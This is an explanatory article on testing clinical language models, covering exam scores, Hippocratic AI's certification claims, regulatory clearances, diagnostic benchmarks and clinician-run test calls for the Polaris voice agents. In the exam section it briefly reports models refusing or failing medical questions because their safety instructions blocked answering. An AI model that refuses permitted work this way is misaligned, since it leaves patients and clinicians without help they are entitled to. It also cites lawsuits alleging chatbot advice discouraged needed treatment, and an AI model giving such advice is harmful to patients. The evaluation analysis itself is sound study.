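# Testing and certifying clinical language models: exams, clinician feedback, bedside manner and outside certification

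## What must be shown before a language model talks to patients?

A clinical language model is a large language model that a company has built, tuned or sold for use in healthcare. Some of these models answer doctors' questions or write up their notes. Others call patients after an operation, explain a blood test or suggest a diagnosis, and no clinician reads the reply before the patient gets it. As evidence that their models are safe, companies cite exam scores, clinicians' ratings, a good manner with patients, or a certificate from an outside body. These measure different things, so a model can do well on one while failing at another.

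A language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing by having it predict the next fragment of a word and adjusting its internal settings whenever it predicts badly. The trained model can write fluently about almost anything, including medicine, but it will imitate a website of bad medical advice as readily as a textbook. So developers tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations that nurses have written or corrected, until it answers the way they want. Many also let it search a library of medical papers before it replies.

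Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a tuning method that matters a good deal in healthcare. People compare a model's replies to the same question and mark the one they prefer. The developer trains a second program to predict those preferences, then adjusts the language model to produce more of the replies that the second program scores highly.

Developers run benchmarks to find out whether the tuning worked. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed way of scoring, so anyone can compare two models, or one model before and after a change. The items might be a thousand multiple-choice questions, or a hundred written cases with a panel of doctors marking the answers. A score is more useful the more closely the items resemble the work the model will do.

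### Who already asks, and what they use

Many people already ask chatbots about their health, without waiting for the evidence. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. Five weeks earlier, the company's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) gave the number as 230 million. Both figures are OpenAI's own counts and include questions about insurance and healthy habits as well as illness. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on an independent Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. It found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health purpose, 25% use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. The last group is the main concern, because a wrong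 answer could keep someone at home who should be in an emergency department.

Whether a wrong answer gets caught depends a lot on who reads it. A clinician-facing tool gives its answer to a professional, who can reject it. The main American example is OpenEvidence, a chatbot that helps doctors decide on treatment and requires a federal provider number at sign-up. The company says about 650,000 US physicians use it (Boing Boing, *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice*, 2026). A patient-facing tool gives its answer directly to the patient, who usually can't tell when a confident paragraph is wrong.

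Tools also differ in whether they are meant to diagnose patients. Doctronic, a US website, offers visitors who type in their symptoms "a diagnosis and treatment plan in minutes", but states in its disclaimer that it "does not practice medicine" or give medical advice. Non-diagnostic work includes reminders, paperwork and follow-up calls. Hippocratic AI, a US company, sells voice agents for such work to hospitals and other health organisations. In a July white paper, Hippocratic AI (2026) describes agents calling back patients who had dropped out of follow-up care. The company states on its website that the agents "do not diagnose or prescribe" and that they hand over to a human nurse when necessary.

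The line between diagnostic and non-diagnostic work is not always clear. Suppose an agent rings a patient a week after surgery to check that she is taking her tablets, and she mentions that one calf is swollen and she is short of breath. The agent need not name a blood clot, but it must recognise that her symptoms require escalation, meaning a handover to a human clinician. That judgement is very close to the ones the company has promised to avoid. Keeping a model away from diagnosis therefore lowers the stakes of most calls, but not of calls like this one.

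### Hippocratic AI's three grounds

Hippocratic AI (2023) announced $50 million of seed funding in its launch release of 16 May, before it had a product on the market. The company said that, to build a safer model, it had focused on certification, RLHF with healthcare professionals, and bedside manner.

The company's "certifications" were tests. It ran its model on 114 of them and reported that it beat GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on 105. MedCity News' *Meet the Startup Promising to Deliver the 1st Healthcare-focused Generative AI Model* (2023) breaks the 114 down into 106 exams for particular healthcare roles, three published benchmarks and five new benchmarks of bedside manner. The company developed those five itself, and it counted them as certifications even though it also listed bedside manner as a separate ground.

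The company said it had engaged healthcare professionals to rate the model's responses, which it described as RLHF. Its chief executive, Munjal Shah, promised that the company would not launch the model in any role until professionals who do that job today agreed it was "ready and safe". For example, dieticians would have to agree before the company launched a dietician model.

RLHF uses ratings to change a model, but the process alone doesn't show whether the changed model is safe. The test Shah promised would be much better evidence because a finished system could fail it, provided that the professionals see enough of the system's poor responses. The release did not say how many of them had to agree or what would happen if they were split.

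Meenesh Bhimani, the chief medical officer, argued that bedside manner affects patients' emotional well-being and the quality of outcomes, and that this holds for billing agents and schedulers as well as doctors. Bhimani cited "many studies" without naming any. They were presumably studies of human beings, so separate evidence is needed on whether warmth from a program has the same effect.

The company also limited its claims. Shah told MedCity News that it had avoided diagnostics for safety, and mentioned "eventual FDA reviews" (the Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices in the US). The company's first commercial product followed in June 2024, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Hippocratic AI lands $126M series C to expand patient-facing AI agents*.

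### What "certified" can mean

Hippocratic AI's launch release did not name any outside body that had certified the model. "Certification" now has four meanings in healthcare that have little in common, and the company was using the loosest one.

A language model that passes an exam written for people has only answered the questions. A nurse who passes the licensing exam has also been through nursing school and supervised work on wards, and a board can take away her licence.

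"Certified" may instead describe a hospital. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a voluntary certification in the Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare. The next month Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a health system in New Jersey, announced that it was the first to earn it, after a review of how it manages AI safety, oversight, privacy, transparency and staff training. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman notes that the programme "does not evaluate or certify individual AI products". A certified hospital could therefore still buy a poor chatbot, though the certificate suggests that someone there is responsible for noticing the problem.

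"Certified" can also mean that a product has met a private standard. A standards body or a company writes a list of requirements, checks a product against it and issues a certificate. The certificate is evidence only about the requirements on that list. If they deal with data security, it is evidence that patients' records will stay private, but not that the model's advice is good.

In the remaining sense, which has legal force, a regulator has authorised a medical device. The law firm McGuireWoods (2026) reports that on 25 June 2026 UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it describes as the first medical software to use patient-facing language models. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) traces the clearance to 23 December 2025 in the FDA's public database and identifies the device as prescription software for managing insulin in adults.

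UpDoc's clearance is narrow. According to Steptoe, another law firm, the patient's own doctor defines the treatment plan, a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose, and the language model handles the conversation. The FDA put the app in the same product category as drug dose calculators. The decision does not approve language models as medical advisers, or even this one on any subject but insulin.

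### From a right answer to a healthier patient

A safety case is an argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a model that talks to patients, the argument is a chain of four links:

1. Knowledge: the model has the medical facts right.
2. Behaviour in conversation: it uses them well with a person who is worried, vague or mistaken.
3. Effect on what patients do: people act sensibly on what they have heard.
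4. Health outcomes: they end up better off, or at least no worse, than they would have been without the tool.

Each step can fail even when the one before it succeeds. A model may correctly list the signs of a heart attack but not ask a patient about them. Or it may ask about them and advise calling an ambulance, but the patient may go to bed instead.

Exams and question-and-answer benchmarks test a model's knowledge. They are easy to run and most useful when a model fails, because a bad score is a good reason to keep it away from patients, while a good score only justifies giving it a harder test.

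Testing how a model behaves in conversation requires other methods: simulated patients, written cases, clinicians' ratings, rubrics (lists of weighted criteria for a good reply) and monitoring of live conversations. Results can differ greatly depending on the method. OpenAI had physicians write replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and had other physicians compare these with its models' replies. OpenAI reports that, across 3,500 reviewed responses, the reviewers rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians. But *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) cites NOHARM, a benchmark of 100 clinical cases on which the related model GPT-5.5 gave potentially severely harmful recommendations 8.9% of the time. That was the lowest rate among 20 general models; the highest was 24.6%.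 Omissions accounted for 77% of the severe failures.

Both findings can be true, because a model's replies can usually be clearer and more complete than a busy doctor's and still omit something important one time in eleven. Average ratings hide the errors that a safety case must address. Judging whether a rate like 8.9% is high requires the rate for unaided doctors on the same cases.

Klaus and MacCarthy also point out that four tools for clinicians did better on NOHARM, with rates of 2.9% to 5.4%, and lament that the public cannot use them. The complaint is fair, but the rates might not stay this low if patients used the tools. The benchmark consists of clinical consultations, and a frightened person describing their own chest pain gives different information from a doctor summarising a case.

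The grounds Hippocratic AI offered in 2023 covered only knowledge and conversation. Its exams tested knowledge, while its bedside-manner scores and the agreement it promised to get from professionals concerned conversation.

There is much less evidence about what patients do next. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 online crowd workers, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Thirty of the 63 followed the advice, and 12 cross-checked it. People followed and checked advice from search engines and health websites more often, so this small group was somewhat wary of chatbots but did little to verify them. In a West Health-Gallup survey that Klaus and MacCarthy cite, 14% of respondents said that AI advice in the previous 30 days had led them to skip seeing a healthcare provider they would otherwise have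 seen. Whether that is bad depends on what was wrong with them, since skipping an appointment for a cold saves everyone time. To test properly how chatbot advice affects what patients do, researchers have to know the right course of action in advance, give real people the chatbot, and compare their decisions with those of a group that doesn't use it.

The public evidence on health outcomes is mostly anecdotes and company counts. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) describes two lawsuits against OpenAI. In one, a Florida man alleges that he nearly died after a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, because ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment. The other is from the family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy who died after tapering off her medication. If the allegations are true, they show how a reply can lead to serious harm, but not how often it does.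 Fierce Healthcare reports Shah's claim of more than 115 million patient interactions with "no safety issues". That claim depends on what the company counts as a safety issue and how thoroughly it checks for them. A patient who deteriorates ten days after a reassuring call may never be counted, and without a comparison group nobody knows how such patients would have fared otherwise.

Utah has been more open about the evidence it lacks. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which Doctronic's AI handles requests to renew existing prescriptions. The company already had a study of the system's answers. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the system matched clinicians' diagnoses in four out of five urgent-care telehealth cases and that its treatment plans aligned with theirs in 99%. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic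 AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents, with a licensed practitioner still authorising every request. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

Requiring outcome trials for every tool would be excessive, since some, such as appointment reminders, can do only limited harm. The FDA addressed this problem in an August 2026 discussion paper, which proposes no binding rules. According to a summary by the law firm Covington (2026), risk rises with how strongly the software directs someone towards an action and how serious a wrong output would be. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* describes the evidence the agency is considering. Benchmarking comes first, followed by clinical confirmation using increasingly rigorous methods: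 tests on past cases, "shadow" running alongside normal care, standardised patients, clinicians' adjudication and, for some devices only, prospective studies that follow patients over time. Under that approach, a billing assistant might need only good evidence about its conversations, while a model that tells people whether their chest pain can wait would need evidence about what happened to them afterwards.

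## Does passing medical exams show that a model is safe?

In 2023, Hippocratic AI's model beat GPT-4 on 105 of 114 tests. The two models tied on six, and GPT-4 scored higher on the other three, according to MedCity News. Hippocratic AI's model won by at least 5 percentage points on 74 tests and by at least 10 on 43. On the North American pharmacists' licensing exam, for example, Hippocratic AI reported 91.1% for its own model and 70.9% for GPT-4, which it listed as a 20.2% improvement.

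The company included ten of the exam results in its launch release and referred readers to its website for the rest. Its model scored 88.6% on the registered nurses' exam, and GPT-4 scored 76.2%. On an exam for lactation consultants, the company's model scored 98.9% and GPT-4 scored 79.3%. On one for professional coders, who turn diagnoses into billing codes, the company's model scored 71.0% and GPT-4 scored 65.3%.

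The release doesn't give the number of questions on each test, but one can sometimes work it out from the percentages. The scores on a hospital safety quiz fit 33 questions, of which Hippocratic AI's model answered 24 correctly and GPT-4 answered 16. The scores on the dieticians' exam fit 49 questions, so the 12.3-point lead was six questions. On a test that short, a five-point lead is only two or three questions and could easily be luck. But luck could not explain winning on 105 of 114 tests, so the model probably was better than GPT-4 at answering questions of this kind.

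It is harder to tell whether the model passed the exams. The company said it had passed more than 100 certifications, but the release doesn't give the pass marks, so readers can't know whether 71.0% on the coders' exam was a pass. The company also didn't say where the questions came from. Licensing boards keep their live questions secret, so developers usually have to use practice questions, which may be easier than the real ones.

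A more serious gap concerns the training data. Practice questions circulate online, often with the answers, and a model trained on these questions may simply reproduce the answers. To guard against this, a developer can search the training text for the test questions or have clinicians write new ones. The release mentions neither. According to a press article that the Alliance of CEOs republished, chief executive Munjal Shah declined to name the healthcare datasets used in training, so outsiders couldn't check.

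Hippocratic AI said in a company description on a job board that the model was "trained to pass" the 114 certifications. This doesn't necessarily mean the company trained it on the test questions, but training a model for an exam can raise its score without making it any better at the job.

### From failing scores to Microsoft's diagnostic system

Language models went very quickly from failing US medical licensing questions to scoring highly on them. In *Evaluating AI in context*, Armitage (2025) dates the first pass to 2023 and describes it as a big deal at the time. In March of that year, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reported that GPT-4 did significantly better than GPT-3.5 on standard medical question sets. An article republished by the Alliance of CEOs gives licensing exam scores of 86.65% for GPT-4 and 85.4% for Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model. Some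 specialised tools have since scored above 97%.

Munjal Shah warned in the same article that each company was using its own subset of the licensing exam, which made the scores hard to compare. When Hippocratic AI tried to approximate the subset used for GPT-4, its model scored 0.43 points higher than GPT-4. The specialised model therefore had practically no advantage on the licensing exam, which every developer cared about. Its big leads came on exams that got less attention, such as the one for lactation consultants.

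Exams on which every serious model scores above 90% do little to distinguish the models, so researchers have moved on to harder tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a paper in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case step by step. An "orchestrator" program has a language model simulate a panel of clinical experts. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system first selects questions about the patient's history and identifies what matters in the physical examination. It then orders tests and revises its hypotheses as the results come in.

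The test is interactive too. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes exercises made from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or system being tested starts with limited information. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, has the case file and reveals a finding only in reply to a specific question. If asked for a test that the file doesn't mention, the Gatekeeper can make up a result that fits the case. The final version added 325 emergency department records, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), and another AI system marked each final diagnosis against the documented one.

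MAI-DxO got 83.2% of the journal cases and 80.3% of the emergency cases right, while generalist physicians averaged 36.1% and 46.8%. The 36.1% is for doctors who could use textbooks and online references. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives 22% for doctors without them. The size of the lead therefore depends a lot on what the doctors may look up. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), which first announced the system, reported a success rate more than four times that of experienced physicians, but on the journal cases the system's rate is a little over twice that of doctors with references.

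These results are impressive and show far more than a multiple-choice score does, because the system had to find the relevant facts itself. The comparison is still somewhat unfair to the doctors, who were generalists working alone on puzzles from many specialties. In practice they would have called a specialist. Every case also had a documented diagnosis, so the benchmark gives little indication of how often the system would send a healthy person for a biopsy. The simulation also did not measure treatment or patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' assessments.

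A separate study of emergency diagnosis found a smaller lead. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model, given medical profiles and patient histories, reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians. The model worked from text alone, while emergency doctors must also consider images, sounds and how patients behave. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) quotes David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, as saying the technology was "possibly ready for prime time". For Reich, the open question was how to use it in clinical work in a way that improves care.

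### What an exam score measures

Construct validity is how well a test measures what people take it to measure. A nursing exam is a decent measure of nursing knowledge. Boards also treat a pass as one sign that the candidate can nurse safely. This is reasonable for people, because someone who knows the material has almost always picked up other abilities while learning it.

Curt Langlotz, a Stanford professor of radiology, said in 2023 that when humans take these exams, "we're making all kinds of assumptions" about their training and experience. A model may have real knowledge, but its score is not a sign that it can do the other things a safe nurse can do.

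Exam questions also come with part of the clinical work already done. The question writer has chosen the facts that matter, put them in medical language and included the right answer among the options, none of which a patient does.

Researchers can find out how much a model relies on such help by changing the exam but not the medicine, for example by replacing the right option with "none of the other answers". A candidate who has worked out the diagnosis will see that it is missing and choose the new option, while one who has only learned which phrases tend to go with which symptoms will be drawn to a familiar wrong answer. However, the change makes the question harder for anyone, because the candidate must now rule out every alternative. A somewhat lower score therefore doesn't prove that a model had memorised the original.

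Removing the answer options altogether makes a test closer to what happens in a clinic. Researchers at Harvard and Stanford did this with CRAFT-MD, a testing framework published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to Harvard Medical School, they tested four language models on 2,000 short case descriptions covering common primary-care conditions and 12 medical specialties. One AI program played the patient and answered questions in everyday language. Another graded the final diagnosis, and human experts then reviewed the encounters, including how well the tested model had gathered information.

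All four models did well on exam-style questions. Their accuracy fell when they had to give open-ended answers instead of choosing from options, and they did worse in a conversation than with a summary of it. They often failed to ask the right questions, missed important parts of the history and had trouble putting scattered facts together. Pranav Rajpurkar, the senior author, said that diagnostic accuracy dropped significantly in even the most sophisticated models.

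This is good evidence against inferring conversational skill from an exam score, because the underlying cases were the same and only the presentation changed. It is weaker evidence about current systems, because the four models are old and MAI-DxO's results suggest that a newer system can be very good at deciding what to ask next. But the Gatekeeper that MAI-DxO questioned had the whole case file and answered with clinical findings. A real patient may forget the tablets she stopped taking last month, or not think them worth mentioning. CRAFT-MD's simulated patients talked like people, but they were programs too. Using programs let the researchers process 10,000 conversations in two or three days, plus about 15 hours of expert time. They estimated that human patients and graders would need well over 1,000 hours. Trials with members of the public are slower, but they are needed to show how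 models perform with real people.

### How dangerous the wrong answers are

An ordinary exam also penalizes all wrong answers equally. A model loses one mark whether it mistakes one harmless cyst for another or mistakes a cancer for a cyst. A licensing board can accept this because a new doctor's senior colleagues will catch many of the worst mistakes, but a patient-facing model may have nobody to catch them.

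*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces RadSaFE-200, a benchmark of 200 text-based multiple-choice radiology questions that separates high-risk errors from other wrong answers. A radiologist marked whether acting on each option could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or serious mismanagement. Wrong answers marked this way count as high-risk errors. As a check, a second radiologist labelled every option without seeing the first one's labels.

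The researchers gave the questions to 34 models from seven families, ranging from tiny ones to some of the largest that anyone can download. Each model answered under six conditions:

- closed-book, with only the question and its options;
- clean evidence, with a short explanation by a clinician who knew the right answer;
- conflict evidence, which is the same explanation plus one distracting sentence;
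- standard retrieval, with passages looked up in Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference;
- agentic retrieval, with a report that an AI system compiled from Radiopaedia in several steps;
- maximum context, with as much retrieved text as the model could take in.

They also measured what they call dangerous overconfidence. This is a wrong and clinically risky answer that a model keeps giving, with little variation, when asked the same question again and again. The averages over all 34 models were:

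| Condition | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Clean evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Conflict evidence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Standard retrieval | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Agentic retrieval | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| Maximum context | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

Wind and colleagues conclude that safety did not improve in step with accuracy. For example, switching from standard to agentic retrieval raised accuracy by about two points, but it also slightly increased high-risk errors and raised dangerous overconfidence from 5.7% to 8.0%. A hospital that chose between the two by accuracy would pick the one with more high-risk errors.

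However, the conclusion is a bit stronger than the table supports. The two conditions with by far the best accuracy also had by far the fewest high-risk errors. In all six conditions, between 40% and 47% of wrong answers were high-risk, so high-risk errors rose and fell roughly in line with errors overall. The two kinds of retrieval differed by between one and two high-risk errors in 200 questions. Accuracy seems to be a rough guide to safety that stops being useful when two systems have similar scores.

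The study's results for teams of three models that vote on each answer are a good example of this. Without any evidence to consult, a team of mid-sized models got 86.5% of the questions right and a team of much larger models got 85.5%. An ordinary exam would show almost no difference between them, but the mid-sized team made high-risk errors on 4.5% of the questions (nine) and the team of larger models on 7.5% (fifteen). With numbers this small, some of that gap may be chance.

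A developer also can't easily filter out dangerous answers by checking how consistently the model gives them. On a scale where 100 means the same answer every time, the models averaged 94.9 on correct closed-book answers and 87.8 on high-risk errors. The models also tended to make high-risk errors on the same questions. On the 15 worst questions, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models chose a high-risk option. An average score can therefore hide a situation that nearly every model gets wrong, and checking the answer with a second model won't necessarily help.

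The set-up mattered more than the choice of model. Wind and colleagues attribute 45% of the variation in high-risk errors to the set-up and only 8% to the model family. Some of that 45% comes from including clean evidence, which no real product could have, because whoever wrote it already knew the answer. Still, an exam tests a model in one particular set-up. When a company adds a document library, new instructions or a voice interface, the old score may no longer apply to the product patients use.

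RadSaFE-200 is also a multiple-choice exam, in one specialty and without images, so the limitations of tidy questions and ready-made options apply to it too. Its contribution is that clinicians labelled the dangerous options in advance. Doing the same would make any exam a better measure of safety, and would cost little compared with a clinical trial.

### What exams are good for

Researchers relied heavily on exams in the first years after ChatGPT's release. *A Systematic Review of Testing and Evaluation of Healthcare Applications*, by Bedi, Liu and colleagues, covered 519 studies published between January 2022 and February 2024, and later appeared in the medical journal *JAMA*. Only 5% of the studies used data from real patient care. The most common task was testing medical knowledge, for instance with licensing questions (44.5%), while just 3.3% of studies looked at conversation. Accuracy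 was measured in 95.4% of the studies, but only 1.2% examined whether a model's certainty matched how often it was right. The reviewers compared testing a model on hypothetical medical questions to giving a car a multiple-choice test before letting it on the road.

These figures describe an early period, and the reviewers sorted most studies by title and abstract alone, so they may have missed some use of patient data. In April 2025 Nigam Shah, a Stanford data scientist and one of the reviewers, told Armitage that about 95% of published evaluations did not use electronic health records, which matches the review's figure and probably comes from the same count. The better work has changed since then. The MAI-DxO study, for example, included 325 emergency records.

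Exams are still useful as a cheap filter. A model that doesn't know which drugs interact dangerously should not be advising people about their tablets, however well it talks. Munjal Shah defended Hippocratic AI's tests in roughly this way in 2023, calling them "necessary but not sufficient". That is the right claim to make for them, and it is much more modest than the word "certification" suggests.

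A model can also fail an exam for reasons other than ignorance. One unnamed commercial model in Hippocratic AI's results scored 0.0% on the pharmacists' exam. Random guessing would normally do better, so the model probably refused to answer or answered in a format that could not be scored. Nigam Shah describes the same problem at Stanford, where some models did worse than they should have because their safety instructions stopped them from answering medical questions.

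Exams work better as a filter when they match the model's job. Hippocratic AI was right that passing the doctors' licensing exam isn't enough for a model that will work as a dietician or explain bills, and it sensibly tested its model on exams for those roles. Stanford's MedHELM goes further by replacing exams with tasks such as summarising a patient's record or writing a clinical note. It has more than 120 scenarios in 22 categories, and its developers compared six models on them. Rubric benchmarks also go beyond exams by scoring free-form answers to health questions against written criteria.

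An exam remains useful after a model passes it, because the developer can rerun the same questions on every new version. If the model's nursing exam score drops from 88% to 80% after an update, the developer has good reason to hold the update back until it knows why.

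## How do clinicians test a model before release?

The most direct way to test how a model treats patients, without using real ones, is to have clinicians phone it and pretend to be patients. Hippocratic AI has done this hundreds of thousands of times with Polaris, the system behind its voice agents. It has published detailed results for several versions, but the results don't always agree.

*Polaris* (Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version. A speech recogniser turns the patient's words into text, Polaris writes a reply, and a synthetic voice reads it out. Polaris consists of a main language model that carries the conversation and specialist models that check subjects on which mistakes are dangerous, such as medicines and lab results. For example, if a patient prescribed 40 mg of a diuretic twice a day mentions taking 80 mg in the morning, the medication model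 compares this with her record and prompts the main model to correct her. The company reasons that a specialist model may catch what the main model misses. This is sensible, although Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that specialist models can also raise false alarms and give the main model conflicting instructions.

One specialist model decides when to escalate a call to a human nurse. It first has to recognise a symptom, which can be hard because a patient who mentions "a pain in the neck" may mean a problem at work or actual neck pain. The main model then works through a fixed list of follow-up questions. Once the patient has answered them, the specialist model decides whether to transfer the call.

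The system has grown a lot since then. Its first main model had 70 to 100 billion parameters, the settings that training adjusts. According to Hippocratic AI's *Benchmarking Polaris 5.0*, the current one has 700 billion and works with 31 other models.

### The 2024 test calls

For the first published test, the company recruited more than 1,100 US-licensed nurses and more than 130 physicians. It gave each a set of cases, with a patient's background and a reason for the call, and asked them to add detail from their own experience with patients. The 2024 paper highlights three kinds of call: a follow-up after a hospital stay for heart failure, a check-in about chronic kidney disease, and preparation for a colonoscopy. After their calls, the clinicians filled in a survey, much of it about bedside manner and the quality of the conversation. One item covered whether the agent had given incorrect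 medical advice and how much harm that advice might cause.

To see how human nurses would do, the company also randomly chose 60 of the nurses to play patients on calls with a separate team of nurses, who had the same patient notes and the same list of things to cover.

| Possible result of the advice | Polaris, rated by nurses | Polaris, rated by physicians | Human nurses, rated by nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
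| Nothing incorrect | 96.94% | 96.20% | 81.16% |
| Incorrect but harmless | 1.74% | 2.19% | 14.72% |
| Minor harm | 1.28% | 1.46% | 4.12% |
| Severe harm | 0.04% | 0.15% | 0.00% |
| Death | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The results cover just over 3,475 calls with Polaris, which is a lot for a study of this kind but few for estimating how often severe errors occur. The reported percentages are consistent with one call with a severe error among about 685 for the physicians, and one among about 2,800 for the nurses. The physicians' rate is about four times the nurses', but the difference isn't meaningful with only one such call in each group.

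Polaris gave incorrect advice much less often than the human nurses did. But the nurses' errors were all minor or harmless, while two of Polaris's could have caused severe harm. Which was safer depends on how one weighs many small errors against a few serious ones, and the rate of correct advice doesn't account for severity.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The raters knew when they were talking to an AI, and they may have judged it more kindly or more harshly than they would a colleague. Only 60 of them rated human nurses, and no physician did. The company also left out participants whose first calls lasted fewer than twenty turns or about four minutes. It had a good reason, since someone who hangs up after a minute hasn't tested much, but the rule may also have removed some of the worst calls, because people hang up on a system that keeps misunderstanding them.

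### Testing one skill at a time

The company also tested individual skills. For most, researchers took a snippet of conversation between a nurse and an actor playing a patient, added one more line from the patient, and had each system reply. Nurses and other reviewers then marked the replies. Two skills required longer phone calls: identifying a drug when the patient garbled its name, and recommending dishes at a chain restaurant. GPT-4 used the same phone line, speech recogniser and voice as Polaris.

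| Task | GPT-4 | Polaris | Nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a lab value in the normal range? | 78% | 96% | 94% |
| How has a lab value changed over time? | 86% | 92% | – |
| How does a medicine affect a lab value? | 74% | 80% | 63% |
| Is the patient taking the prescribed dose? | 97% | 94% | 92% |
| Is an over-the-counter drug unsuitable for the patient's condition? | 56% | 89% | 46% |
| Is an over-the-counter dose too high? | 38% | 82% | 58% |
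| Which drug does the patient mean? | 91% | 96% | – |
| What can the patient eat at this restaurant? | 28% | 74% | – |
| Is this the right patient? | 96% | 100% | – |
| What is the hospital's or insurer's policy? | 36% | 86% | – |

Polaris did better than GPT-4 on every task except checking prescribed doses, and better than the nurses on every task where the company tested both. These results fit the company's argument for specialist models, but they are weaker evidence that its models are better. Mukherjee and colleagues ran GPT-4 in what they call a minimal configuration, without specialist models. Polaris's restaurant advice drew on published menus to which the company's nutritionists had added missing nutrient data by hand. A hospital choosing a product can still fairly compare the two, but it shouldn't conclude that GPT-4 would do this badly with the same menus.

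The nurses' scores are low enough to help explain why human nurses made errors on almost one call in five. Few people remember the maximum daily dose of every allergy tablet, and nurses on a ward could look it up. The study didn't measure how well nurses would have done with a drug reference.

Polaris failed to handle an excessive over-the-counter dose properly in 18% of tests, but the nurse raters found something incorrect in only about 3% of its calls. Both figures can be right because most callers don't report an overdose. An error rate per call depends on how often callers bring up something difficult, so a developer can lower it by adding easy calls without improving the model. Likewise, in live use, a campaign of appointment reminders will produce a lower error rate than one about blood thinners.

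### The three-tier review

The company later expanded these tests and set up a formal procedure for dealing with errors. Bhimani (2025), in *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, reports that 6,234 US clinicians, nearly all of them nurses, evaluated 307,038 calls. They had 11.5 years of clinical experience on average. The calls covered a prototype and the first three versions of Polaris. Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026), in *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, describe the three tiers:

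1. The clinician on the call talks to the agent as a patient would and flags anything that seems unsafe.
2. A nurse on the company's own staff, with special training, decides whether the flagged advice really was wrong and how much harm it could do.
3. A physician in emergency medicine or primary care rules on the difficult cases.

The company then fixes the problems and tests again. Bhimani reports that the rate of correct advice rose from about 80% for the prototype to 96.79% for Polaris 1.0, 98.75% for Polaris 2.0 and 99.38% for Polaris 3.0.

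This procedure is much better than a survey alone because a caller who misunderstood something can't add an error to the count, and a physician decides severity, on which nurses and doctors may well differ. It also tests what the system tells people, including mistakes it makes because it misheard them.

The first tier is the weak point, because if the caller doesn't flag an error, no nurse or physician looks for it later and the call counts as correct. Callers have to play a role, keep up a conversation and check medical advice all at once. Most of them are nurses, and in the company's own tests nurses dealt correctly with only 58% of excessive over-the-counter doses. A caller who mentions a dangerous dose by accident, rather than on purpose, may not know what to listen for.

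Omissions are especially easy to miss, because the caller has to notice a question that the agent never asked. Most of the severe failures on the NOHARM benchmark were omissions. If phone calls are similar, the flags may be missing the most common kind of dangerous error.

### Three sets of figures for Polaris 1.0

Hippocratic AI has published three different sets of safety figures for the first version of Polaris.

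| Polaris 1.0 | 2024 (nurse raters) | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 96.94% | 96.79% | 93.23% |
| Incorrect, no harm | 1.74% | not given | 4.55% |
| Minor harm | 1.28% | 1.32% | 1.83% |
| Severe harm | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.32% |
| Risk of death | 0.00% | not given | 0.06% |

The 2024 and 2025 figures probably differ only because the later ones pool the nurses' and physicians' ratings. Pooling the 2024 ratings gives two severe errors in about 3,490 calls, or 0.06%. It also gives 96.79% correct advice and 1.32% minor harm, exactly matching the 2025 figures. The 2025 rates for Polaris 1.0 therefore seem to be based on about 3,500 calls, far fewer than 307,000.

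The 2026 figures are harder to explain. Calls with a risk of severe harm are more than five times as common as in 2025, and about one call in 1,700 now carries a risk of death. Elsewhere in the 2026 paper, Mukherjee and colleagues give almost the same rates for "early iterations", with confidence intervals. The width of an interval depends on the number of calls, and these intervals imply about 13,000 calls. Roughly 43 of those would carry a risk of severe harm and seven a risk of death.

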